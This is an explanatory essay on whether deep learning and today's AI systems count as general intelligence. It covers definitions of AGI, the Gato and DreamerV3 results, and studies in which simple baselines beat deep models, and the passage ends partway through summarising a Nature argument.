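# Is Deep Learning Already General, and Does the Definition of AGI Exclude Some Humans?

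## What is said to be general: a method, a system or a mind

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with the breadth of human cognitive ability, though people disagree about how well it would have to perform. In September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought AGI was here. Within days Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that it had arrived. Neither man gave a definition, test or threshold for the claim, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

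Some of the confusion arises because "general" can describe a training method, a single trained system or a mind, and a claim that is true of one may be false of the others.

### One method, many models

Deep learning, the technique behind Astra and most other well-known AI systems of the past decade, is a way of building a program without writing out its rules. An engineer starts with a model, which is a very large formula full of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights are arranged in many layers, and each layer passes its output to the next. The engineer then supplies data, such as labelled photographs or sentences missing their last word. The model produces an answer for each example, and an error measure expresses as a single number how far that answer is from the right one. The training program works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error,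 then adjusts the weight in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this over a huge number of examples. Suppose a model has only one weight, *w*, and multiplies its input by it. If *w* starts at 1, an input of 2 gives the answer 2, and if the right answer is 6, the squared error is 16. At that point the error falls at a rate of 16 for each unit of increase in *w*, so a program with a step size of 0.05 adds 0.05 × 16 = 0.8 to *w*. The next answer is 3.6, the squared error drops to 5.76, and further rounds move *w* towards 3. A modern model has billions of weights, but the procedure is broadly the same.

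That procedure works on many kinds of data besides photographs and sentences. An engineer who wants a different program changes the data and the error measure, and often the shape of the model, then runs the same kind of training again. People call deep learning a general method because it can be applied to many problems in this way, with a new model for each. The models themselves may be very narrow. A network trained to spot tumours in scans cannot play Go. A hospital with fifty such models has fifty narrow systems, and the method's success in training all fifty is no evidence that any one of them could perform another's task.

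A general system is a single trained model that handles many kinds of task without retraining. The obvious candidates are large language models (LLMs), which learn from enormous amounts of text. The core of their training is as specialised as a chess engine's. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* explains that LLMs learn to predict the next word in a passage, and that their breadth comes from the grammar and considerable knowledge of the world this task requires. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that he regards language as an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a machine that masters it also gains a much broader capacity. Other researchers dispute this. Training also now includes more than next-word prediction. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* lists reinforcement learning, in which a model earns a reward for successful results, among the advances that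 OpenAI credits for its latest model.

The boundaries of a system are not always clear. Around the time of the September announcements, OpenAI also disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra translated it into a formal language and checked it. AGI Society sensibly concluded that Astra does not have an ability just because another of the company's models has it.

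The software around a model, which engineers call a harness, raises a similar difficulty. It feeds the model its inputs, stores its notes and carries out its actions. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a machine can explore unfamiliar environments and work out their goals without written instructions. On this test, the same model, Astra, scored 62.7% with the testers' standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. How capable "the system" is therefore depends on whether the adapter counts as part of it.

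### What it would mean for a mind to be general

People who call a mind general usually mean more than that it can do a long list of tasks. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1970 that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight." One ordinary person can do all of these things, though they have little else in common.

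Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports that people who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others, and that many researchers attribute this pattern to an underlying quantity called the *g* factor. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, is among those who dispute that explanation. Whatever its cause, the pattern describes differences among people, and a machine's scores may not correlate in the same way.

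This affects how much one can infer from a test. Developers like to give their models standardised exams, but Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, points out that a machine that earns a human's score on the bar exam can't necessarily do the other things the human can. Examiners can reasonably take a person's good answers as a sign of abilities the exam didn't test, because they have known other people all their lives, but in a machine those abilities have to be checked one at a time.

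The parts seem to fit together differently, too. People with brain damage can lose the ability to speak or understand words and still do mathematics, play chess and compose music, so language in humans is partly a separate faculty. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that LLMs have no clean separation between linguistic and reasoning abilities. If he is right, a system could match a person on every task and still be organised very differently.

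Agüera y Arcas complained that many people who now use the term AGI are really asking whether a machine is conscious or has a soul. Tests of mathematics or computer use cannot answer that question, so the Google DeepMind researchers who proposed a grading scheme for AI in 2023 left it out. Their lead author, Meredith Ringel Morris, told Scientific American that how these models achieve their outputs, and whether they replicate anything humanlike, are important scientific questions, but the scheme grades systems by what they can do. Most of the argument over whether AGI has arrived also concerns what systems can do.

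### Breadth and level

A single system can be measured by how many kinds of task it can do and by how well it does them. Systems exist with every combination of broad or narrow range and high or low skill.

| | Modest level | High level |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | A poor chess program | Deep Blue |
| **Broad** | An early language model | A capable adult |

In a weekend, a student can write a chess program that makes legal moves but loses to almost anyone who knows the game. Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could do nothing but play chess. It relied on searching enormous numbers of positions and used no deep learning, so narrowness is not a defect of one technique. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, would attempt to continue a news story, answer a question, summarize a text or translate French, but it did most of these things badly. A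 capable adult would lose to Deep Blue at chess but can read a lease, cook dinner, comfort a friend and pick up a new card game in a few minutes, all to a decent standard.

Musser treats level of performance as a second dimension, independent of generality, and cites the pocket calculator as superhuman but narrow. He is right that the two concepts are distinct, but measuring generality still depends on level, because nobody can count the tasks a system "can do" without first deciding how well it must do them. GPT-2 could translate French if any recognisable attempt counts, but not if the reader needs to rely on the result.

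Suppose a test covers ten kinds of task, and a machine outperforms 95% of adults on six of them, 40% on two and only 5% on the remaining two. If the standard is to beat the weakest twentieth of adults, the machine meets it on all ten tasks. If the standard is the median adult, the same machine meets it on six, and the count stays at six if the standard rises to the top tenth. Researchers often call a profile like this "jagged". A single figure for such a system's level can mislead, because the average hides the two tasks on which the machine does worse than almost all adults.

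The DeepMind scheme classifies systems as narrow or general and separately grades their performance. But as Scientific American notes, the paper does not specify which tasks to use or how many of them distinguish a general system from a narrow one.

### Where the term came from

The founders of AI research wanted broadly capable machines. By the late 1990s, much of the field was working on single problems, and Deep Blue was the famous success. Mitchell says the term "artificial general intelligence" became popular among computer scientists who thought their colleagues had lost sight of the original goal. The term distinguished their goal from what came to be known as narrow AI, programs that each do one well-defined job.

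The phrase "artificial general intelligence" has two independent origins. The physicist Mark Gubrud used it in 1997 in a discussion of automated weapons production and military operations, but hardly anyone noticed. A few years later, a group of researchers that included Ben Goertzel was looking for a book title. The fullest account is in Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary that cites no documents, so some details may be unreliable. According to this account, the group considered and dropped "real AI" and "synthetic intelligence". Shane Legg, who had just finished his master's degree and later co-founded DeepMind, then suggested "artificial general intelligence" on a mailing list, partly because the abbreviation was easy to say. The group settled on the name in 2002. Around 2005, Gubrud pointed out in an online discussion that he had used it first, and the others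 checked and found he was right.

Joanna Bryson, now a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Germany, was working in AI at the time and remembers the name as "a pejorative". She told Scientific American that it divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and those supposedly wasting their time on limited aims, although many of those aims, including game-playing, later helped the whole field. Goertzel, by contrast, told Musser that in the 1990s people regarded anyone who talked about building real thinking machines as "a nutcase".

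Goertzel also says that "the human level is an arbitrary point." His circle saw no reason to think that human intelligence was the limit, and expected machines to exceed it. The best-known definition from this circle therefore does not mention humans. In 2007 Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter informally proposed that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that acts, whether animal, person or program. The definition covers both breadth, as the range of environments, and level, as the degree of success in them.

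They also gave a formal version, which shows what the informal one commits them to:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments carry more weight than complicated ones. The sum covers every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. Nobody can calculate the result exactly, because no procedure finds the shortest program in every case, so the formula is an ideal to approximate. Υ measures intelligence as a matter of degree, with no threshold above which an agent counts as "generally intelligent".

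In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus use the 2007 definition to argue against people who say that AGI is already here. They read it as placing robustness and generalisation at the core of intelligence, and they hold that success on familiar tests shows neither. This may be a good argument about how well current systems cope with novelty, but even someone who fully accepts the definition would need a separate reason for saying how much robustness and generalisation is enough.

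### Two questions to keep apart

Experiments can show what current systems can do, however hard those experiments are to design. But people have to decide how much a system must do before it counts as general, because test results can't settle that.

People can agree on the first and still differ on the second. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, takes the standard to be a well-educated adult, and he told Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI, even though the models are astounding." Agüera y Arcas says that AGI came when the models began to have language, years earlier and with far weaker systems. The two men could accept all the same results and still contradict each other. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that Brockman gave his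 own opinion and then left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. Without a stated threshold, it is unclear what they would be deciding.

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, follows a better order in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* by defining AGI before testing a model. He defines it as a machine as good as most human experts at most intellectual work that a person can do on a computer, and notes that this leaves out the physical world, dealings with other people and most actual jobs. He then gives Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 a series of tasks and concludes that it is "almost" AGI. A critic could dispute his assessment of the model's work, which more testing might settle, or ask why the standard should be experts when most people are not experts at most things. If the standard were ordinary adults, the same performance might fully qualify as AGI.

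The definition of AGI matters outside academia because some governments' AI strategies and policies now refer to the term. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American that a regulation to fit all of its definitions is "simply impossible". Drafters have to choose a threshold, and their choice can determine which systems the law covers and who is responsible for what those systems do.

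## The case that deep learning is already a general method

The claim that deep learning is already general is easiest to defend as a claim about the method. An engineer with enough examples and a numerical measure of error can use the same training procedure in almost any field and get a model that does better than guessing.

Researchers remarked early on how widely deep learning worked. *Why AI development is going to get even faster. (Yes, really!)*, a blog post about a book of interviews by David Beyer, quotes the roboticist Pieter Abbeel: "Everybody who tries something seems to get things to work beyond what they expected." Usually, he said, results fall short of expectations. Oriol Vinyals had developed a network that plotted short routes between points on a map, and Brendan Frey's company was using machine learning to interpret the genome, a job at which he considers people "very bad".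 The field had no decent theory to explain these successes. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's head of AI, compared his colleagues to people trying to invent flying machines without the formulas of aerodynamics. Confidence in the method rested on its record, which doesn't guarantee success in new fields.

### The same steps for a sentence and a robot

In 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, a model trained on text, images, video games and robot control. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna et al., 2022) describes the training in enough detail to trace how it handles two very different problems: continuing a sentence, and choosing the torques, or turning forces, for a simulated robot's joints. Gato was trained on both with a single network, but an engineer could follow the same steps with two separate networks.

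The designers started with examples of good answers. For text, they used web pages, books, news articles and code. For the robot, they used recordings of specialist programs that had already learned each task by reinforcement learning, and kept only attempts that earned at least 80% of the specialist's best sustained score.

They then turned everything, from pages of prose to robot movements, into rows of whole numbers called tokens. Text is fairly easy to convert, because it can be split into fragments from a dictionary of 32,000, numbered from 0 to 31,999. A torque can take any value on a continuous scale, so they squeezed the scale into the range from −1 to 1, cut it into 1,024 equal bins and numbered the bins from 32,000 upwards. A torque that scales to 0.3 falls in bin 665 and becomes token 32,665.

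The network reads a row from the left and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The error for that token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the token that really followed. If *p* was 0.25, the error is 1.39. If an adjustment to the weights raises *p* to 0.5, the error falls to 0.69. The formula is the same for a word fragment and a torque, and the total error is a sum over all the tokens:

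L = −Σ m · log p(token | earlier tokens)

The designers set m to 1 for text and actions and to 0 for anything they didn't want the network to predict, such as the contents of images. The training program then adjusted the weights a million times to reduce L.

So the network, the error measure and the adjustment procedure can stay the same while the subject changes completely. But the designers still made many decisions. They chose the dictionary, the number of bins and the order of the tokens, and gave some datasets more weight than others. Because many tasks look alike at the outset, they began a quarter of the training sequences with a sample from the same task. They also limited the network to about 1.2 billion weights so that it could control a real robot without delay.

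Some of these decisions need knowledge of the problem. Dividing torques into bins, for example, discards the fact that they lie on a scale. If the right answer is bin 665, the error measure penalises a confident guess of bin 666 as much as a confident guess of bin 3, although bin 666 would hardly change the movement and bin 3 would drive the joint hard the wrong way. The network has to learn from data that neighbouring bins are similar, and someone had to judge that it could.

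The robot half of the recipe also relied on examples that existed only because specialist programs had already learned the tasks. The condition "given data" is hard to meet in fields where good answers are scarce or nobody can recognise one.

### Why no method works on every possible problem

The idea of a general learning method faces a mathematical objection. Suppose a porch light depends on three yes/no facts: whether it is dark, whether anything is moving outside, and whether it is the weekend. These facts have eight possible combinations, and the light could be on or off in each, so it could follow any of 2⁸ = 256 rules, or functions.

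A learner sees six of the eight combinations, and in those the light is on whenever it is dark and off otherwise. The two it hasn't seen both have something moving at the weekend, one in the dark and one in daylight. The six observations rule out all but four of the 256 functions.

| Remaining function | Unseen case in the dark | Unseen case in daylight | Right answers for a guess of "on, off" | Right answers for a guess of "off, on" |
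|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | On | Off | 2 | 0 |
| B | On | On | 1 | 1 |
| C | Off | Off | 1 | 1 |
| D | Off | On | 0 | 2 |
| **Average** | | | **1 of 2** | **1 of 2** |

Guessing "on, off" follows the obvious rule that the light comes on in the dark, but it averages 50%. So does guessing "off, on", which contradicts everything the learner has observed, and so does guessing "on" twice or tossing a coin.

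Wolpert proved in 1996 that on problems with yes/no answers, every learner's accuracy on unseen cases is exactly 50% when averaged over all possible functions. Another version of this "no free lunch" theorem shows that every learner will probably do badly on some task that a different learner does perfectly. People often cite these results as proof that each field needs its own specially designed method.

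Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, reply that the proof depends on treating all functions as equally likely. In the porch example, if function A has a probability of 70% and the other three have 10% each, the obvious guess is right 80% of the time on average and the perverse one 20%. The theorem rules out a method that works on every conceivable problem, but a method can still work on most of the problems people have if those problems tend to involve certain kinds of function and the method favours the same kinds.

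Goldblum and colleagues argue that real data and neural networks both lean towards simplicity. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the data, which is the quantity K in Legg and Hutter's formula. The chance that a random string can be shortened by 20 or more bits is below one in 500,000. Real data can often be shortened much more. A network that predicts a dataset's labels well can compress them, because storing the network and corrections for its errors takes less space than storing the labels themselves. The researchers achieved large savings this way on most of the tables and image collections they tested. A function drawn uniformly at random from all functions would almost never produce such data.

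Researchers tested GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on number sequences generated by short arithmetic expressions. For instance, (2 + *i*) × *i* gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the shortest expression for it grew longer. Untrained versions of GPT-2, with random weights, also produced simple, repetitive sequences far more often than chance would, so some of the preference for simple patterns comes from the network's design.

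In one experiment, they took spreadsheet-like tables on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays and turned each row into a small picture, with one pixel for each column. They then trained a network designed for photographs on these pictures. The design of such a network relies on neighbouring pixels being related, but in these pictures it meant nothing for two pixels to be neighbours. The network still learned to classify new rows well, and its bias toward simple solutions was nearly enough to explain how well it did.

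This is good evidence that a badly mismatched network can get *some* result from a table. But the test compared the network's actual error with a theoretical limit on that error, so it doesn't show whether a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of simple questions and needs much less computation, would have done better.

The same researchers also think that a computer could do much of the expert's choosing. If it picked the best of 100 million candidate models by testing each on 20,000 examples kept out of training, they calculate a more than 99% probability that the winner's score would be within 3.4 percentage points of its true performance, even allowing for luck in the selection. They admit that nobody could practically carry out this procedure, but they use it to show that selection needs surprisingly little data.

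They also acknowledge the limits of transformers, the kind of network behind Gato and nearly all current language models. A transformer does a bounded amount of computation on each input, which prevents it from carrying out many algorithms that a programmer could write in a few lines. Recursive problems, in which a procedure has to call itself, are a known weakness. A function can have a short program and still be hard for a transformer to learn.

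If real problems are mostly simple, that helps deep learning, but it also helps the many older methods that favour simple functions. One of Goldblum and colleagues' examples is a polynomial, a sum of powers of *x*, with a penalty that discourages the higher powers. It contains no neural network, yet it handled both small and large datasets.

### Gato: one set of weights for 604 tasks

Reed and colleagues designed Gato to handle every task with the same weights, a more ambitious goal than a general method. They trained the network on 604 tasks in about four days. They scored its control tasks on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the performance of the specialist program that supplied the examples. They report that Gato scored above 50 on more than 450 of the 604.

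Gato's results are much less impressive when judged by a higher standard. On one set of 45 simulated robot tasks, it passed 50% of the specialist's score on 44, 80% on 35 and 90% on only three. It equalled or beat the average human on 23 Atari games, while a network of the same design and size trained only on Atari did so on 44. Gato could also caption photographs and hold a conversation, though its designers described its replies as often superficial or factually wrong.

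Gato's designers also tested whether training on many tasks helped the model learn new ones. They kept four tasks out of training, then trained smaller versions of the model further on a limited number of demonstrations of each. On the task of swinging up a pole balanced on a cart, earlier training on all the other data gave the best results. On a boxing game it didn't help, and a network that started from random weights seemed to do better. The designers suspected that the game looked too different from the rest of the data.

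Gato did better in a test on a real robot arm. It had learned to stack red blocks on blue ones, and the researchers wanted it to stack blue on green. After training on 500 new demonstrations, which took under three hours to record, and some simulated ones, it succeeded 60% of the time. A network trained from scratch on the new task succeeded once in 200 attempts.

Some people thought Gato had nearly settled the question. VentureBeat reported that DeepMind's research director had tweeted "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!", though the model's performance on many tasks was mediocre. O'Reilly's *Closer to AGI?* objected that roughly 600 abilities are few, and asked whether a general intelligence would need thousands or millions, and whether anyone could even list them. That is a fair objection to counting tasks, but the boxing result points to a more basic problem, which is that training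 on many tasks does not always help with the next one.

### DreamerV3: one set of settings for 150 tasks

DreamerV3 is a better test of the method itself. Most reinforcement-learning programs need careful adjustment for each new kind of problem. An engineer who moves one from video games to robots has to find new hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, such as how much to change the weights at each step. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues designed DreamerV3 to avoid this work, as they describe in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025).

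Dreamer has three networks. The world model compresses the agent's observations and learns to predict the result of each action, including any reward. The critic estimates the long-run reward from a given situation. The actor chooses the actions, and it learns from short sequences that the world model predicts, so it needs less experience of the real game.

The difficulty is that a setting that suits one problem can ruin another. A game might give a reward of 1 or of 1,000, and an error measure that works for the small number may cause huge, unstable changes to the weights with the large one. Dreamer's designers therefore had the networks predict a compressed version of such quantities:

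symlog(x) = sign(x) · log(|x| + 1)

A value of 1 becomes 0.69 and a value of 1,000 becomes 6.91, so a thousandfold difference shrinks to a tenfold one. Several similar techniques keep other quantities within a manageable range.

The researchers ran Dreamer on more than 150 tasks in eight groups. These included 57 Atari games, 16 games with randomly generated levels, 30 tasks in three-dimensional mazes and similar spaces, and 20 simulated robot tasks, tested both with readings from the robot's body and with camera images. Dreamer matched or beat the specialised programs in nearly every comparison. The program EfficientZero still held the record on a version of the Atari test that allows only two hours of play, but the researchers excluded it because it restarts levels early, which makes a fair comparison difficult.

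The best-known result came from *Minecraft*, a game in which the player explores an endless world and makes tools from materials found there. Getting a diamond requires obtaining a chain of 12 items, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes. Dreamer learned to do it without human examples or a graded series of lessons. It found diamonds in every training run within 100 million steps (about 100 days of play), which took nine days on a single graphics processor. An earlier program that learned from recordings of human players had used 720 processors for nine days.

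*TransDreamerV3* (2025) reasonably criticizes Dreamer for obtaining diamonds only occasionally and performing unevenly across tasks. This is compatible with the headline result, since every trained agent found diamonds but none found them in every game. Dreamer's researchers also made the game somewhat easier by giving the agent ready-made crafting commands and shortening the time needed to break blocks. They shortened it because a program that picks its actions partly at random can almost never hold a button down for hundreds of steps.

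"A single configuration" also needs a small qualification, because the researchers varied how much Dreamer trained per step of experience to suit each benchmark's budget. When they removed the stabilising devices one at a time, each proved critical for some tasks and made little difference to others. The expertise that used to go into tuning each application had gone into designing the algorithm. This helps anyone with a new problem, who no longer has to repeat that work.

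Dreamer's successes, however, came from separately trained agents. Hafner and colleagues list a single world model for all their domains as a direction for future research. Reed and colleagues had drawn the same distinction three years earlier, noting that researchers often reuse a design and its settings across tasks but reuse the weights much less often.

More recent work has narrowed this gap without closing it. *SEAgent* (2025) describes a program that learns to operate computer software by practice. The researchers first trained one agent on all their applications together, and it did worse than agents that each specialised in one. They then trained the specialists separately, used the specialists' successful attempts to teach a single model, and let that model practise on all the applications. It outperformed both the first agent and the specialists' combined results. One agent could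 handle all the applications well in this case, but the order of training mattered, and people had to discover it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) still describes one agent that performs well across diverse environments and tasks as an objective.

### Does it beat something simpler?

"Some result" is a low standard. A deep network that predicts tomorrow's temperature will beat random guessing, but so will a rule that tomorrow will be like today. Researchers call such a rule a baseline, and comparing the network with a good baseline shows whether it is worth the resources it uses.

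Genetics should suit deep learning. Laboratories have measured the activity of thousands of genes in millions of single cells, and prediction errors are easy to calculate. Several groups have used these data to train foundation models, which are large models that others can adapt to particular tasks. One task is predicting how all the other genes respond when an experimenter turns one or two genes up or down. This interests drug companies because it could save them many experiments.

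In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested five foundation models and two other deep-learning models. Their first dataset recorded the effects of turning up 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the effects of turning up the other 62 pairs. The researchers repeated this with five random splits.

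The main baseline added the separate effects of the two genes. If turning up gene A raises a third gene by 0.5 on a logarithmic scale, and turning up gene B raises it by 0.2, the baseline predicts that turning up both will raise it by 0.7. Every deep model had a substantially larger error than this baseline, which uses no data on pairs.

Adding the effects of two genes can't predict surprises, in which the two together do something that neither effect would suggest. These surprises are the main reason for wanting a more sophisticated model, and the researchers found 5,035 of them among 124,000 possible cases. Here too, none of the deep models beat the baseline, which this time always predicted no change from an untreated cell. For most genes, the predictions of three of the foundation models were the same regardless of which genes had been altered. Those models learned very little about the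 task, which is close to a failure even by the standard of "some result".

The deep models did no better with single genes that were absent from their training data. None could consistently beat a simple linear model, or even the average of the training results. Giving the linear model information from similar experiments on another type of cell improved the predictions more than using a large network did.

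The researchers took some care to be fair. They asked the models' original developers to review their code, and when one group sent a correction that made its model worse, the researchers reported the better version. But they used only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines, and three of the foundation models weren't designed for this task.

Later work mostly supports them. *Systema* found that simple averages did about as well as three established deep models across ten datasets. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025), by researchers at Pfizer, also found that a simple method beat the best deep models. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports a similar result on four datasets for a related task, predicting how a group of cells absent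 from the training data will respond to a stimulus.

*Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review of the field, accepts that many benchmarks favour the linear baselines but cites newer ones on which foundation models do better by other measures, and concludes that "the jury is still out". Which measure matters depends on what a laboratory wants to do with the prediction. Developers have at least begun to test their models against stronger baselines. *PerturbNet predicts single-cell responses to unseen chemical and genetic perturbations*, which presents a newer deep model, uses Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' linear model as a baseline.

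Comparing a method with a weak baseline can make the method look more general than it is. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* introduced one of the models that addition later outperformed. The paper had reported that its model outperformed the alternatives, but one of them had not been designed to predict the effects of unseen genes.

### Weak opponents in physics

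*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) found the same problem on a larger scale. It looked at partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as pressure and velocity change across space and time. Engineers already have good numerical programs for solving these equations, so the main reason to use a neural network is speed.

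A review searched for every article that used machine learning to solve an equation related to fluids and compared its speed with that of a standard method. In 76 of the 82 articles it found, the machine-learning method was supposedly faster.

McGreivy and Hakim then applied two rules. The comparison had to be at equal accuracy or equal running time, and the method used for comparison had to be efficient for the problem. The first rule matters because a standard program can also run faster if its user accepts a less accurate answer. Without this rule, running the same program on a coarser grid could count as a large improvement in speed. Sixty of the 76 articles, or 79%, broke at least one rule. The 14 that clearly passed tended to report smaller improvements.

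The two physicists also repeated ten of the comparisons, mostly from highly cited articles, using stronger standard methods. The standard method won seven. In nine of the ten, the stronger standard method was at least a hundred times faster than the one in the original article.

Machine learning did win the other three, so the review doesn't show that networks are useless in this field. It also left out physics-informed neural networks, a popular family of methods, because they were already known to be slower at this kind of problem. A later physics paper, *Evaluation of data driven low-rank matrix factorization for accelerated solutions*, accepts the finding and argues that the quick spread of deep learning into loosely related sciences has made selective reporting worse. If researchers publish mainly their successes, that partly explains the impression that everyone who tries the method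 gets results. Abbeel's remark may accurately describe what he saw and still exaggerate how often the method works.

Some failures occur outside the range of the training data. *Benchmarking scientific machine-learning approaches for flow prediction around complex geometries* tested several networks on flows from the top and bottom tenth of the range of Reynolds numbers, which indicate how turbulent a flow is likely to be. All of them did much worse there, with little difference between designs. An engineer who knows which range is missing can respond by collecting data from it.

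In other fields, the data may contain few patterns to learn. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* notes that predictions of social outcomes have strong limits even with complex models and large datasets. The recipe will run on life histories as readily as on airline delays, and it will produce a prediction either way. But a better network won't improve that prediction if the outcome depends largely on chance or on events that nobody recorded.

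So the strongest claim about the method is somewhat too strong. Deep learning can be tried on almost any problem that has data and a measurable error, and it often finds patterns. But it has to be compared with simpler methods in each field, and for gene perturbations it usually hasn't done better so far.

### From a general method to a general system

Deep learning can work on many problems and still produce narrow systems, like the fifty models in the hospital example. *The AI Race* (Sublime, 2024) gives two examples from games. DeepMind successfully applied the technique behind AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, to chess and shogi. AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft II, beat top human players but could at first play only one of the game's three factions, and only on maps it knew. Even human beginners adapt to a new map without trouble.

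One way to resist this conclusion is to count the training procedure as part of the system. People are considered general even though they have to learn tasks such as chess. A machine that encountered an unfamiliar problem, gathered its own data, chose an error measure, trained a new model and used it would have a good claim to generality, even if each model it made were narrow.

In most of the work described here, people did those jobs. Goldblum and colleagues suggest treating a model and the human who selects it as a single learner. That combination can handle an enormous range of problems, but much of its range comes from the human. Dreamer automates the tuning, though its users still have to supply an environment and a reward. The more of this work a machine can do unaided, the closer a general method comes to being a general system.

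The method's success weakens the old assumption that vision, language and movement each need a different kind of machinery. Gato showed that one network, with a single set of weights, could do all three with some skill. This does not guarantee that a system will be highly skilled, or that its skill will extend to tasks outside its training data. Researchers have to test both in each system, including language models, whose training text already contains a vast number of tasks.

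## The case that today's systems are already generally intelligent

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and the Stanford computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that a system trained on many tasks is still narrow if it can't go beyond what its engineers had in mind. By that standard Gato was narrow, because its designers had chosen all 604 tasks it could perform. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought language models such as ChatGPT and Claude were different, because they could do a competent job on tasks that nobody had trained them to do.

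### Learning a task from the prompt

They listed five ways these models were general. The models covered any topic people had written about online. They did many kinds of work, from summarising and translating to customer service. Some handled images, sound, video or robot controls as well as text. The models used dozens of languages, and could translate between language pairs that had no example translations in their training data. Finally, users could teach them new tasks by giving instructions.

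The last of these is the most important to the argument. An ordinary network needs more training before it can do a new job, but if a user types "Paris, France; Cairo, Egypt; Lima", a language model will probably continue with "Peru", having picked up the task from two examples without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it can also work without examples. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made up the word "equiantonyms" for pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, such as "wet" and "dry", and suggested asking a model for some. Such a model can take on tasks that weren't in its training text, as long as someone can describe them.

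Their claim covers only "information tasks" that people can do, that a user can pose and a model can answer in ordinary language, and that someone can score. The models of 2023 also invented court cases and made simple mistakes in arithmetic. The two men admitted this but said that fixing every flaw would mean building a superintelligence. That conclusion is hasty, because a pocket calculator adds reliably without being superintelligent.

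Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared the models of 2023 with ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, which dates from 1945. Today's computers are far faster, more reliable and easier to use, but ENIAC's operators could already program it with loops and conditional instructions, which the earlier Differential Analyzer did not allow. Similarly, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expected people to look back on the 2023 models as the first true, if flawed, examples of AGI.

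The comparison works better as a prediction of how people will write the history than as an argument. Given enough time and memory, a general-purpose computer can carry out any calculation that another computer can, so a slow one gives the same answers later. Nobody has proved anything like this about the competence of language models. If a model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and never catches its own mistakes, its chance of completing 100 steps correctly is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and giving it more time won't help. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, doubted that Alan Turing, who worked out the idea of a universal computing machine, would have applied the same idea to intelligence.

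Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also argued that general intelligence should be measured on a scorecard with many dimensions, on which progress is gradual. They gave the example of a test made up entirely of five-digit sums, on which models seem to acquire arithmetic suddenly as they grow. If the test includes shorter sums and gives partial credit, the improvement looks smooth. This makes it harder to say that AGI arrived with one generation of models. They did draw a sharp distinction between systems confined to a fixed set of tasks and systems that accept new ones, but a system that accepts new tasks can still do many things badly.

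Agüera y Arcas and Norvig divided their critics into two groups. Empirical critics predict that a certain kind of machine will fail a test, and they are wrong if it passes. Prescriptive critics require a machine to pass the test and also to work in a particular way. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig rejected the second requirement, arguing that passing a good test should be enough and that people should improve a bad one. Much of the later argument has been about whether they can dismiss this requirement so easily.

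### The inference from behaviour

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, made a more systematic case in the journal *Nature*. Eddy Keming Chen is a philosopher at the University of California San Diego, and his three co-authors work there on machine learning, linguistics and data science. Their argument comes to this:

1. People are generally intelligent.
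2. People recognise general intelligence in each other from conversation, behaviour and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head.
3. The same evidence should count in the same way for a machine.
4. Current language models supply that evidence across many domains, often at a high level.
5. So current language models are generally intelligent.

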